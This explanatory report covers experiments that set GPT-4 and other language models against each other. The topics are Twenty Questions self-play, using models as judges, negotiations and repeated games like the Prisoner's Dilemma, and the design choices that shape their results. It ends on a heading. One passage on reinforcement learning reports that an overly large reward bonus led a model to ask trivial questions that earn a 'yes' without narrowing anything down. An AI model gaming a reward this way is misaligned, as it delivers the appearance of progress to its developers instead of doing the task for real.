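# Setting GPT-4 and other language models against each other: experiments, judging and training

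## What a model-versus-model experiment is

A model-versus-model experiment is a study whose result depends on one language model responding to, competing with or assessing another model or a copy of itself. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. OpenAI released GPT-4, the main model in this report, in March 2023. Since then, researchers have set models against each other to study how they interact, to find out which is better at a task, and to produce a training signal for another model.

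### Twenty Questions between two copies

In the game Twenty Questions, one person thinks of an object and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. On 26 March 2023, the programmer evanthebouncy (2023) published *a simple set up to play 20 questions with LLM*, which contains a few dozen lines of code that make GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, play both sides. Two days later, Helm-Burger (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong, *Can GPT-4 play 20 questions against another instance of itself?*

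To play the game with GPT-4 on both sides, a script starts two instances, which are separate runs of the same model. The answerer's prompt (the text that the script sends it) contains the secret word, such as "fish", the latest question, and an instruction to reply yes or no. The guesser's prompt contains the rules and the list of questions and answers so far. The script passes each question to the answerer and each answer back to the guesser. In evanthebouncy's version, the script also cuts every answer to ten characters so that the answerer cannot reveal the word in a long reply.

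A reader of Helm-Burger's post asked why a single instance could not simulate both sides. A model's only information about the game is in its context, which is all the text it has to work from at that moment. In a single conversation, the context used to generate the guesser's questions would include the word "fish", leaving nothing to deduce.

Leaving the word out and telling the model to think of something silently does not help, because the model may then have no secret at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave models ten numbers or ten named things, told them to pick one without saying which, and had a second model ask the questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so the check did not affect the game itself. Most models changed their pick at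 least once in every dialogue. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, switched numbers on 43% of turns. An observer can easily miss a switch from polar bear to panda if every answer so far was true of both animals. The models kept the same pick only when the context stated it.

When two models play 20 Questions, the answerer's prompt has to contain the secret word. Minton (2026), in *I asked two 'smart' LLMs to play 20 Questions with each other*, took this precaution while relaying a game by hand between two browser tabs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down "a lighthouse" before play began, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named it on question 18. One game proves little about either model, but readers can check every answer against the recorded word.

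The idea is older than GPT-4. In *Language Model Cascades* (2022), two prompted agents played a ten-question version of Twenty Questions and got 11 of 40 concepts, mostly plain ones such as "apple" and "cow". The fullest study of the game came from Apple, where Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) used it in all three of the ways above in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*. Their guessers tried to identify everyday objects in one set of games and celebrities in another. GPT-3.5 always answered, so GPT-4's games were cross-play (between different models) rather than self-play (between copies of the same model). The answerer received only the secret and the current question, because adding the whole conversation made its answers less accurate. Volunteers checked 300 of its answers for each set and found about 3% of them wrong.

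As guesser, GPT-4 identified 31% of the objects and 50% of the celebrities, while GPT-3.5 identified 28% and 27%. On smaller sets of 30 items, GPT-4 won 49% of its games with objects and 59% with celebrities, while 108 volunteers playing the same sets won 24% and 31%. Part of that lead probably comes from knowledge rather than strategy, because GPT-4 asked questions about celebrities that require specialist background.

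Because the guesser's whole situation is a piece of text, an experimenter can also swap models in the middle of a game. Zhang and colleagues scored each game as

S = 1 − 0.02 × max(turns − 5, 0) for a win, and S = 0 for a loss,

so that a win on turn 15 earns 0.8. On the objects GPT-4 averaged 0.26. When Vicuna 7B, a much weaker model, took over GPT-4's conversation for the final guess alone, the average fell to 0.10. GPT-4 finishing Vicuna's conversations managed 0.08, hardly better than the 0.07 Vicuna earned by itself. Good questions were wasted without a good last inference, and the last inference could not rescue bad questions. The transcripts show odder things too. GPT-4 failed on "yoga mat" in all five runs, each time after asking whether the object was made of plastic and then considering only objects it took to be typically plastic.

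### Roles, and what decides a result

A player is a model that acts in a game, negotiation or debate, so the guesser and the answerer are both players. A debater is a player that argues for an assigned position in front of a judge. A judge is a model that researchers ask to grade an answer or choose between answers, and its verdict is the grade, preference or tie it gives. In safety testing, an auditor is a model that probes another model, the target, for bad behaviour. A teacher is a model that supplies the examples or grades from which another model learns. One model can hold several of these roles in the same study, and authors use the words in different ways. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call their answerer the "judge", although it grades nothing and is a player in the sense used here.

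The experiment also needs a way to decide who won or which answer was right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the guesser wins if its text contains the exact secret word and loses if it has not done so within twenty turns. A rule like this is free to apply and gives the same result every time, but it only compares text. A guess of "cell phone" fails when the secret is "smartphone", while in evanthebouncy's code the question "Is it a fisherman?" counts as a correct guess of "fish". Rules can also test the answerer. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a scripted program asks the questions, and the model loses as soon as it contradicts an earlier answer.

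An answer key is a set of correct answers known independently of any model in the experiment. For example, the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2 is 0, even if two players and a judge all agree on a different answer.

When neither a rule nor an answer key can score the result, researchers have a model judge it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) adds a third model, GPT-4o, to Twenty Questions to decide after every turn whether the current guess is correct. A judge of this kind can accept "cell phone". Zhang and colleagues decided against using a judge because the scores would depend on which one they picked. Essays and advice often can't be scored any other way, and most of the difficulties with model-versus-model experiments arise because the judging model's verdict can be wrong.

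### Sampling, temperature and training

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software samples, or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The software replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales so that the total is 1. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, they keep those values at T = 1. Zhang and colleagues wanted varied questions and steady answers, so they chose T = 0.8 for the guesser, which would raise "yes" to 0.74, and T = 0.2 for the answerer, which would raise it to almost 0.99. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Because sampling is random, the same two models can win one game and lose the next, so Zhang and colleagues repeated everything five times and reported the spread.

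Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities, whereas prompts and temperature leave them unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers take a finished model and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on roughly 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Training the version with 13 billion weights cost about $300. The developers also raised the maximum context length from 512 tokens to 2,048, because a model that can hold only a few hundred tokens loses the beginning of any long conversation.

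Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna 13B on the games GPT-3.5 had won as guesser. Vicuna's success rate at guessing objects rose from 18% to 25%.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of examples. The model acts, receives a reward based on what it did, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded behaviour. Here the fine-tuned Vicuna played against the answerer, with the game score as its reward and a small bonus for each early "yes". It reached 27%, a gain no bigger than the spread between runs. When the researchers set the bonus too high, the model more often asked trivial questions, such as whether the thing was an entity, which earn a "yes" but don't narrow anything down.

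Ordinary conversation has no game score to use as a reward, so developers use human preference data, records of which of two answers a person liked better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. GPT-4 and most chat assistants have gone through this process, which is part of the reason for trusting them as stand-ins for human graders.

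### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

The team behind Vicuna, students and professors from Berkeley and four other universities who publish as LMSYS, needed a quick way to show that their model was any good. Existing tests did not separate chatbots well, and human graders are slow and expensive. LMSYS's *Vicuna*, a blog post of March 2023, therefore reported an evaluation in which GPT-4 did nearly all the work. It wrote the questions, 80 of them in eight categories such as roleplay, coding and rough numerical estimation. Five chatbots answered. For each question the researchers put Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer into a single prompt, and GPT-4 gave each a score out of 10. Adding up the 80 scores gave these totals:

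| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna scored 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the team advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the post's title. In the note for the asterisk, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

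Vicuna answered the questions only once, but its total in the right-hand column ranges from 638 to 704 depending on which model's answers were shown beside its own. GPT-4 scored each answer partly by comparison with the other, so the totals are not on a fixed scale, and "92% of ChatGPT" does not mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. The ranking is more believable than the percentage, but Bard's 8.5-point lead over Vicuna is much smaller than the 66-point range in Vicuna's own totals.

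The method still caught on. A few months later, many of the same people compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also justified using such a model as a judge by arguing that training on human feedback had already brought it close to human preferences.

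For a while, there was also no better model to use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year after its release. No later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in early 2024, and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. For most of 2023, GPT-4 was therefore the obvious choice for anyone who wanted the strongest available grader or opponent. This made results from different laboratories easier to compare, but it also meant that many of those results shared any faults GPT-4 had as a grader.

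GPT-4 is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. Globaia, which charts the same index, puts it at 122 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, at 174. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Findings about GPT-4's skill as a player or judge therefore apply to a model from 2023, and newer models need to be tested separately to see whether they share a particular weakness.

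Researchers also cannot easily check earlier results. OpenAI shut down the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo followed on 23 October. OpenAI says two later models with similar names, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, will remain available until 14 January 2027. The company sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after shutting it down. Without that access, a laboratory repeating a 2023 experiment has to replace GPT-4 with another model, and if the result differs, it cannot tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

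## Choosing the players, the opponents and the rule that decides

"How well does GPT-4 bargain?" is too vague a question to design an experiment around, because the right opponent depends on what the researcher wants to learn. To find out whether GPT-4 gets better prices than Anthropic's Claude 2, the two models have to bargain with each other. To study what happens when a buyer and a seller both rely on GPT-4, it should play both sides. To test whether GPT-4 adjusts to the other side's offers at all, the best opponent may be a ten-line program that makes offers the researcher chose in advance.

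### Copies or rivals

Self-play needs only one model, which makes it the cheapest place to start. But in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average self-play score cannot separate a good model from a bad one. Scale the payoffs so that the two players' shares, u₁ and u₂, always add up to 1. Both players are the same model, so its score is the average of the two shares:

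(u₁ + u₂) / 2 = 1/2

This holds even if one copy takes the entire payoff. In a cooperative game, the sum u₁ + u₂, and therefore the average, depends on how well the copies play together.

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested models in games where the two sides' interests were opposed and in games where they coincided. In their example, two hungry people have opposed interests when they divide a pizza. If both love cheese, they want the same thing when they decide how much to put on, though neither may know it. Each model saw only its own payoffs, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. With a single issue and opposed interests, every model's average payoff was exactly 0.50 in the self-play games that ended in a deal. Where interests coincided, the average payoff from a deal ranged from 0.61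 for Claude 2 to 0.99 for GPT-4.

The opposed-interest games were still somewhat informative, because both copies got nothing if they failed to reach a deal. Claude 2 reached a deal with its copy in 88% of these games, while Cohere's Command model did so in 10%.

When different models negotiated over a single issue on which their interests were opposed, their scores no longer tied at 0.50. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.61 in the deals it made and GPT-4 only 0.46. Self-play was also a poor guide to how often a model would reach agreement with other models. Across all the games, Claude 2's agreement rate fell from 61% in self-play to 50% in cross-play, while the rates of the other four models rose.

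Cross-play scores have their own weakness because they depend on the opponents. GPT-3.5's score of 0.61 measures its results against four particular models from 2023. A tougher opponent in the pool could have lowered that score without any change in GPT-3.5.

### Scripts, and what the players know

In a game between two models, each move may be a reaction to earlier ones. If both models are hostile by round six, it is hard to work out why. A scripted opponent removes half of this problem, because the researcher knows why it makes each move.

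Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, added scripted opponents to ten-round games among GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two cooperators each score more than two defectors. One script always cooperated, another always defected, and a third defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. The third script differs from the first only in its opening move, so any difference in how a model treats the two must come from that move. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection.

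Before calling GPT-4 unforgiving, the researchers varied the information in its prompt. When they told GPT-4 the script's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. One extra sentence changed the finding, so a report on such a game has to include the prompt.

It also matters whether the players know how many rounds there will be. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so a purely selfish player should defect then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in round 9, so the player should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-4's constant defection is therefore defensible in a game of known length. It might be a mistake if the players don't know when the game will end, because cooperating can then earn more points.

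Wording can also favour one side. Akata and colleagues called the options "F" and "J" so that the names would not influence the models. Davidson and colleagues told each model that it represented one of the parties and removed every mention of gender, because a model might otherwise adopt a persona and bargain as that persona would.

### Swapping seats and counting games

The landlord's side of a negotiation may be easier than the tenant's, and an opening offer can pull the final price towards it. Davidson and colleagues therefore had each model play both sides from both starting positions, and averaged the results of the four arrangements. The order of two answers should similarly be swapped when a judge reads them in sequence.

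They ran more than 25 games per model but only about 15 for GPT-4, because it was expensive. More games help only if they contain something new, and the same goes for more turns within a game. When GPT-4 answers one defection with nine of its own, that is a single reaction rather than nine pieces of evidence. If n measurements all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of

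n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten rounds with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one.

Repeat runs have the same problem. At temperature 0, a second run from the same prompt produces nearly the same game, so it adds little information. Akata and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout and checked their main findings by varying the prompt instead. They reordered the options, relabelled them, and turned points into dollars or coins.

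Raising the temperature doesn't guarantee new information either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had Qwen3 models judge the same pairs of answers several times at temperature 0.7. Their errors across repeats correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. For the smallest judge, a single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5% and the majority of five 48.2%. By the formula, five verdicts at ρ = 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent ones.

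Researchers also have to decide whether a number describes one player or the pair, because mixing the two can produce a spurious effect. An agreement involves both players, whereas keeping to a word limit depends on the player writing the message. Davidson and colleagues noticed that models which kept to the limit in self-play did worse in cross-play, while models that often broke it improved. The share of messages within the limit fell from 100% to 81% for GPT-4 and rose from 9% to 41% for Claude 2. The researchers suggested that good models improve weaker ones but do worse themselves as a result. Averaging might explain the changes instead. If a model's cross-play figure covers both players' messages, averaging its self-play rate equally with its opponents' gives about 79% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude 2, even if the players don't influence each other.

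### The rule that decides

Even a mechanical rule involves choices that can change which model ranks first. Davidson and colleagues recorded a "soft" agreement when the two models' private notes accepted the same terms, and a "hard" agreement when both models had also used a fixed phrase to announce the deal. In self-play, Claude 2 reached soft agreements more often than GPT-3.5 (61% to 46%), but GPT-3.5 reached hard agreements more often (40% to 26%).

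How failed games are scored matters just as much. In the single-issue games with shared interests, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.99 to 0.78 when only games that ended in a deal were counted. When failed games were scored as zero, its lead shrank to 0.57 against 0.54. Both rules are reasonable, but the first measures the quality of the deals and the second measures the value of sending the model to negotiate. Choosing between them after seeing the results lets a researcher influence which model wins.

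### A design with three models

Suppose an experiment tests which of three models bargains best over the price of second-hand goods. Each model should play both buyer and seller against the other two models, a copy of itself, and a script that concedes a fixed amount each round.

| Buyer | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Scripted seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–A | A–B | A–C | A–script |
| B | B–A | B–B | B–C | B–script |
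| C | C–A | C–B | C–C | C–script |
| Scripted buyer | script–A | script–B | script–C | not needed |

Three models give 3² = 9 ordered pairings, of which A–A, B–B and C–C are self-play. The script plays both roles against each model, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 pairings, for a total of 15. With ten scenarios (a bicycle, a sofa and so on, each with its own price limits) and three runs of each, every pairing takes 30 games and the study takes 450. Running the full design twice, once with the buyer opening and once with the seller opening, doubles the total to 900.

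The cost depends on how many messages the models write. If every game in the 450-game version lasts ten rounds, with one message from each side per round, the nine pairings between models need 9 × 30 × 20 = 5,400 model messages. The six pairings between a model and a script need only 6 × 30 × 10 = 1,800, since the script's messages are free.

A and B meet in 60 of these games, 30 with each as buyer. But those games cover only ten scenarios, and a model that misreads the sofa scenario once will probably misread it again. Thirty scenarios, each played once with each model as buyer, would also take 60 games and would give a better idea of how the models bargain in general. Repeats are useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how much the outcome of one scenario varies by chance.

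Akata and colleagues' main experiment used this design, without the script. They ran all nine ordered pairings of three models, with 136 games per pairing, for a total of 1,224. Their paper describes 144 types of game, which would have made 1,296 games, and does not explain the difference. A table of planned and completed runs would resolve such questions.

### Recording enough to run it again

"GPT-4" is the name of a family, and a study that gives only this name leaves readers guessing which member played. OpenAI lists these shutdown dates for the dated versions, with the last line taken from its November 2026 list:

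| Version | Shutdown in OpenAI's own service |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's own records are not perfectly clear. Its announcement of the October shutdowns included gpt-4-1106-preview, which it had already shut down in March, and listed "gpt-4-turbo" without the dated version that name refers to. Users of the company's forum pointed out both problems in the thread *Deprecation notice* (2026). OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o versions. Preview versions may get as little as two weeks, which a long study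 can easily outlast.

A model can also change without an error message. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make, told users that workflows set to the old GPT-4 versions would keep running, but with GPT-4.1 answering. The menu might still display the old name. Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Microsoft's *model retirements*, in a version from early 2025, scheduled the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to retire from its Azure service on 6 June 2025, long before OpenAI shut them down. It also planned to move some users of the November 2023 preview to GPT-4o. A usable record therefore includes the host, the date of each run and, where the service returns it, the name of the model that replied.

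Researchers should keep prompts and sampling settings in their own files, because OpenAI has scheduled both its feature for storing reusable prompts and its Evals platform for testing models to shut down on 30 November 2026. Fine-tuned versions of a model also become unavailable when the base model is retired.

Full transcripts are the most valuable part of the record, because other researchers can rescore them even after the models are no longer available. Davidson and colleagues released theirs, so readers can recount the results using hard agreements instead of soft ones. Yang and colleagues kept a less complete record. They had pairs of judges discuss which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when the smallest judge had a strong partner. But their program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, kept the previous verdict after a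 later unreadable reply, and saved neither the replies nor a note of which ones had failed. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the discussion without rerunning the experiment.

### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues measured this by giving the same four sets of answers to different judges and comparing the verdicts with existing labels. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, replacing the Qwen3 judge that has 1.7 billion weights with the one that has 4 billion raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Across four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, neighbouring versions never differed by more than 2.2 points, and none of those differences was statistically reliable. A different judge came first on each of the three sets of paired answers, so no single judge can be recommended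 as the best in general.

Two judges with similar accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 40% of them, when their errors never overlap. Replacing one judge with the other could then change a chatbot's win rate considerably. The audit did not include GPT-4, so it doesn't estimate the effect of replacing it.

A laboratory can prevent its judge from being withdrawn by fine-tuning a downloadable model and keeping the weights. The judge then stays the same while the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models, each with three methods, to pick the correct solution from a pair. Each pair answered a hard mathematics problem with a known answer. All nine judges trained on solutions from older, weaker models did worse on solutions from newer, stronger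 ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Eight of the nine judges trained on newer solutions did worse on the older ones, which suggests that judges struggle with newer solutions largely because they are unfamiliar, though they may also be harder to judge. Retraining on newer solutions improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on the old ones by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Most judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training, in one case by 10 points. Using the same judge for years therefore doesn't make the measurements consistent.

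Before the old judge becomes unavailable, researchers can run both judges on the same stored answers and report how many verdicts change and which players benefit. OpenAI likewise recommends sending representative requests to both models before switching. Once the old judge is unavailable, the new one can still grade the old answers, but researchers can compare the two judges only if they saved the old verdicts.

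## Running games and negotiations between models

A game with a payoff table needs no judge, because the table gives each player a number of points for every pair of moves and a script adds them up. Since 2023 researchers have used such games to study whether GPT-4 and its successors are selfish, forgiving or fair. It is hard to tell whether the scores reflect a lasting disposition in the model or only the prompt, the opponent and the rules of that particular game.

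### From a payoff table to a game

Akata and colleagues ran all their games with the same loop:

1. The script turns the payoff table into sentences, such as "If you choose J and the other player chooses F, you get 0 points."
2. It sends each model the rules, the history so far and a question asking for the next move.
3. It waits for both answers before revealing either, so the players in effect move at the same time.
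4. It looks up the points and adds both moves and both scores to each model's history.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the last round is over.

That history is the only information a model gets. The researchers also limited each answer to a single token, F or J, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma had these payoffs, with GPT-4's points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
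|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| GPT-4 defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Take the scripted opponent that defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on. In round 1 GPT-4 cooperated and got nothing, while the script got 10. In round 2 the script cooperated but GPT-4 defected, so GPT-4 got 10 and the script nothing. The other eight rounds went the same way. Extra information in the prompt changed GPT-4's moves, and with them the totals:

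| What the prompt added | GPT-4's moves | GPT-4 | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cooperates once, then defects nine times | 90 | 10 |
| The script's plan | Defects ten times | 95 | 5 |
| A warning that the other player can make mistakes | Defects only in round 2 | 74 | 74 |

(The last row assumes that GPT-4 went on cooperating after round 3.)

GPT-4 would have earned only 72 points if it had forgiven the script at once, so refusing earned it more. Because this script never retaliates, a player with no grudge would make the same moves to exploit it. A script that defected once and then copied GPT-4's previous move would better distinguish a grudge from exploitation. Against that script, nine defections earn 0 + 10 + 8 × 5 = 50 points, while immediate forgiveness still earns 72.

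### Taking turns

In a game with the old-fashioned name Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7 if both chose football, 7 and 10 if both chose ballet, and nothing to either if they chose differently. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternates, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose football every time:

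| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Football | Ballet | Football | Ballet |
| GPT-4 | Football | Football | Football | Football |
| Points (GPT-4, script) | 10, 7 | 0, 0 | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |

After ten rounds GPT-4 has 50 points and the script has 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 85, so by not alternating, GPT-4 lowered its own score as well as the script's.

GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When the researchers asked it for the script's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. They then had GPT-4 predict the script's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate. The change came in round 5 according to the published paper and in round 6 according to Akata and colleagues' preprint. Both may describe the same game, because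 the script picks football in round 5 and GPT-4 would have picked it anyway. By either account, the totals improve to 71 and 65. The original failure may therefore be due as much to the one-token answers as to GPT-4 itself.

Later models have had mixed success at this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o players tended to choose differently at first and were moderately coordinated by the end, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet players ended up almost perfectly coordinated. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of a model make a single move without communicating, each knowing that it faced a copy. It compared their payoffs with those in the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Copies did better than the equilibrium in most two-player games, but copies of open-weight models (those anyone can download) did worse in the Battle of the Sexes. This can easily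 happen if both copies choose their own favourites. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, two such copies get nothing, while players in the equilibrium where both randomise average about 4.1 points a round.

Akata and colleagues picked these two games as extremes from their set of 144. They scored each model by dividing the points it won by the most it could have won if both players had done everything to help it. GPT-4 averaged 0.854, ahead of the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 (0.839), Claude 2 (0.814) and Meta's Llama 2 (0.697). GPT-4 did best in win-win games, where one outcome is best for both sides (0.992), and worst in games where both do best by settling for their second choice (0.763).

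This scale rewards exploitation, since with the payoffs above a player can score 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma only by defecting against someone who always cooperates. Two players who always cooperate get 0.80 each, and two who alternate perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes get 0.85. The number of games also remains unexplained. The 2025 version of the paper adds two models but keeps the preprint's total of 1,224.

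### Bargaining

In Davidson and colleagues' study, models negotiated in free text, with each turn consisting of a private note listing the terms the model would accept, then a message to the other side. GPT-4 reached a deal in only 28% of all its games against a copy of itself, though its deals were almost perfect when there was a single issue and both sides wanted the same thing. Its games lasted an average of 9.6 rounds out of a possible ten, so a higher limit might have produced more deals. Against other models, its agreement rate was 42%.

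GPT-4's offers matched its own private notes 91% of the time. GPT-3.5's did too, yet it needed only 6.3 rounds, so careless offers don't explain the failures.

The hardest games had two issues, each of which mattered more to one side than to the other. For example, if one person is very hungry and the other loves a thick crust, trading slices for crust leaves both better off than splitting each issue evenly. When the two sides wanted opposite things on both issues, GPT-4 and its copy reached a deal in 5% of games. Those deals were worth 0.52 on average, barely better than an even split, and the average falls to 0.03 if failed games count as zero. No other model gained much more from trading.

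Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, tried a simpler kind of bargaining, the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide $100. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way; otherwise, both get nothing. In a single game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Guo had copies of GPT-4's November 2023 preview play five rounds at a time. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human with three features: payoff maximisation, strategic thinking and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Guo ran 100 games for each combination.

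| Proposer and responder | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | $28.55 | 5.0% |
| Selfish, fair | $30.94 | 17.8% |
| Fair, selfish | $38.83 | 0.6% |
| Fair, fair | $40.28 | 4.4% |

Guo cites a review of 37 studies in which people offered about 40% on average and refused about 16% of offers. Fair proposers offered close to 40%, and fair responders refused close to 16% of offers from selfish proposers, but no pairing reproduced both figures.

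The copies reacted to each other. Proposers lowered their offers after an acceptance and raised them by $4 to $8 after a refusal. Refusals were most common in round 3, and all 72 responders who refused in that round wrote that they hoped for better offers later. Guo had GPT-4 sort these explanations into categories and checked a sample by hand. Even if the sorting was correct, a model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its decision.

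### How much depends on the wording

Guo's copies of GPT-4 also played a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two "fair" copies cooperated 99% of the time and two "selfish" copies 9%. Their prompts differed only in those words. A fair copy with a selfish partner soon stopped cooperating, and the pair's average was 19%. The instruction hardly changed how GPT-4 responded to being exploited. Even a fair copy cooperated only 2% of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected. The instruction made far more difference when the other player had just cooperated. After a round of mutual cooperation, fair copies cooperated again 99% of the time and selfish ones 63%. After a round in which they had defected and the other player had cooperated, fair copies cooperated 75% of the time and selfish ones 10%.

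The setting in which a game is presented also affects how a model plays. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) presented each of four games in five settings, including a summit between heads of state and a chat between friends. They ran each combination 300 times, asking GPT-4 for a single choice with no live opponent. GPT-4 always cooperated in the chat between friends, whatever the payoffs. In the other settings its choices depended mostly on the game, but it treated Snowdrift much like the Prisoner's Dilemma and tended to defect in both, even though mutual defection in Snowdrift is the worst outcome for both players. Lorè and Heydari note that Snowdrift began as a model of nuclear brinkmanship.

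Akata and colleagues answer the objection about wording with robustness checks. They reordered and relabelled the options, wrote cover stories about a cooking competition and a joint project, stated explicit goals, lengthened the games and described the payoffs in words. Joint cooperation with the script that defects once stayed at or below 10% for every combination of labels and currencies except two that paid in coins. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 and the alternating script chose the same option exactly half the time in every combination. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs until ballet became the better option for GPT-4, it switched to choosing ballet every time.

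These checks make it unlikely that a bias toward a particular letter explains GPT-4's choices. They don't test the instructions that changed its choices most in the other two studies, which told it to be fair or described the other player as a friend. Claims about GPT-4's selfishness therefore apply only when it is given a bare description of the game and no instructions about character.

Newer models are no less sensitive to how a game is presented. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the tendency of larger open-weight models to cooperate when they answer without reasoning first to how the game looks on the page rather than to its payoffs. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that results in the Battle of the Sexes varied substantially with the language of the prompt. The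 amount of history shown can also matter. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 53% of the time when it was shown the last 10 rounds and 14% when it was shown the last 80, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round regardless.

### Famous games

Textbooks have discussed the Prisoner's Dilemma for decades, so a model may be repeating a well-known answer instead of working one out. Giving the moves neutral labels such as F and J only partly prevents this. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) disguised the game as a choice between a green and a blue project, but in the sample explanations it prints, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all call their plan tit-for-tat, the famous strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

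A model can recognise a game and still take the payoffs into account. To test whether models do, the researchers kept the story but changed the numbers so that cooperating was best whatever the other player did. Three older models, including GPT-4o, still cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o once justified defecting as "safer" because both players had defected in the previous round. The three newer models cooperated in every round, though they played just one game per condition. This test still gives better evidence than relabelling, because a player that just follows the standard advice for the Prisoner's Dilemma gets this game wrong.

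### When the players know the end

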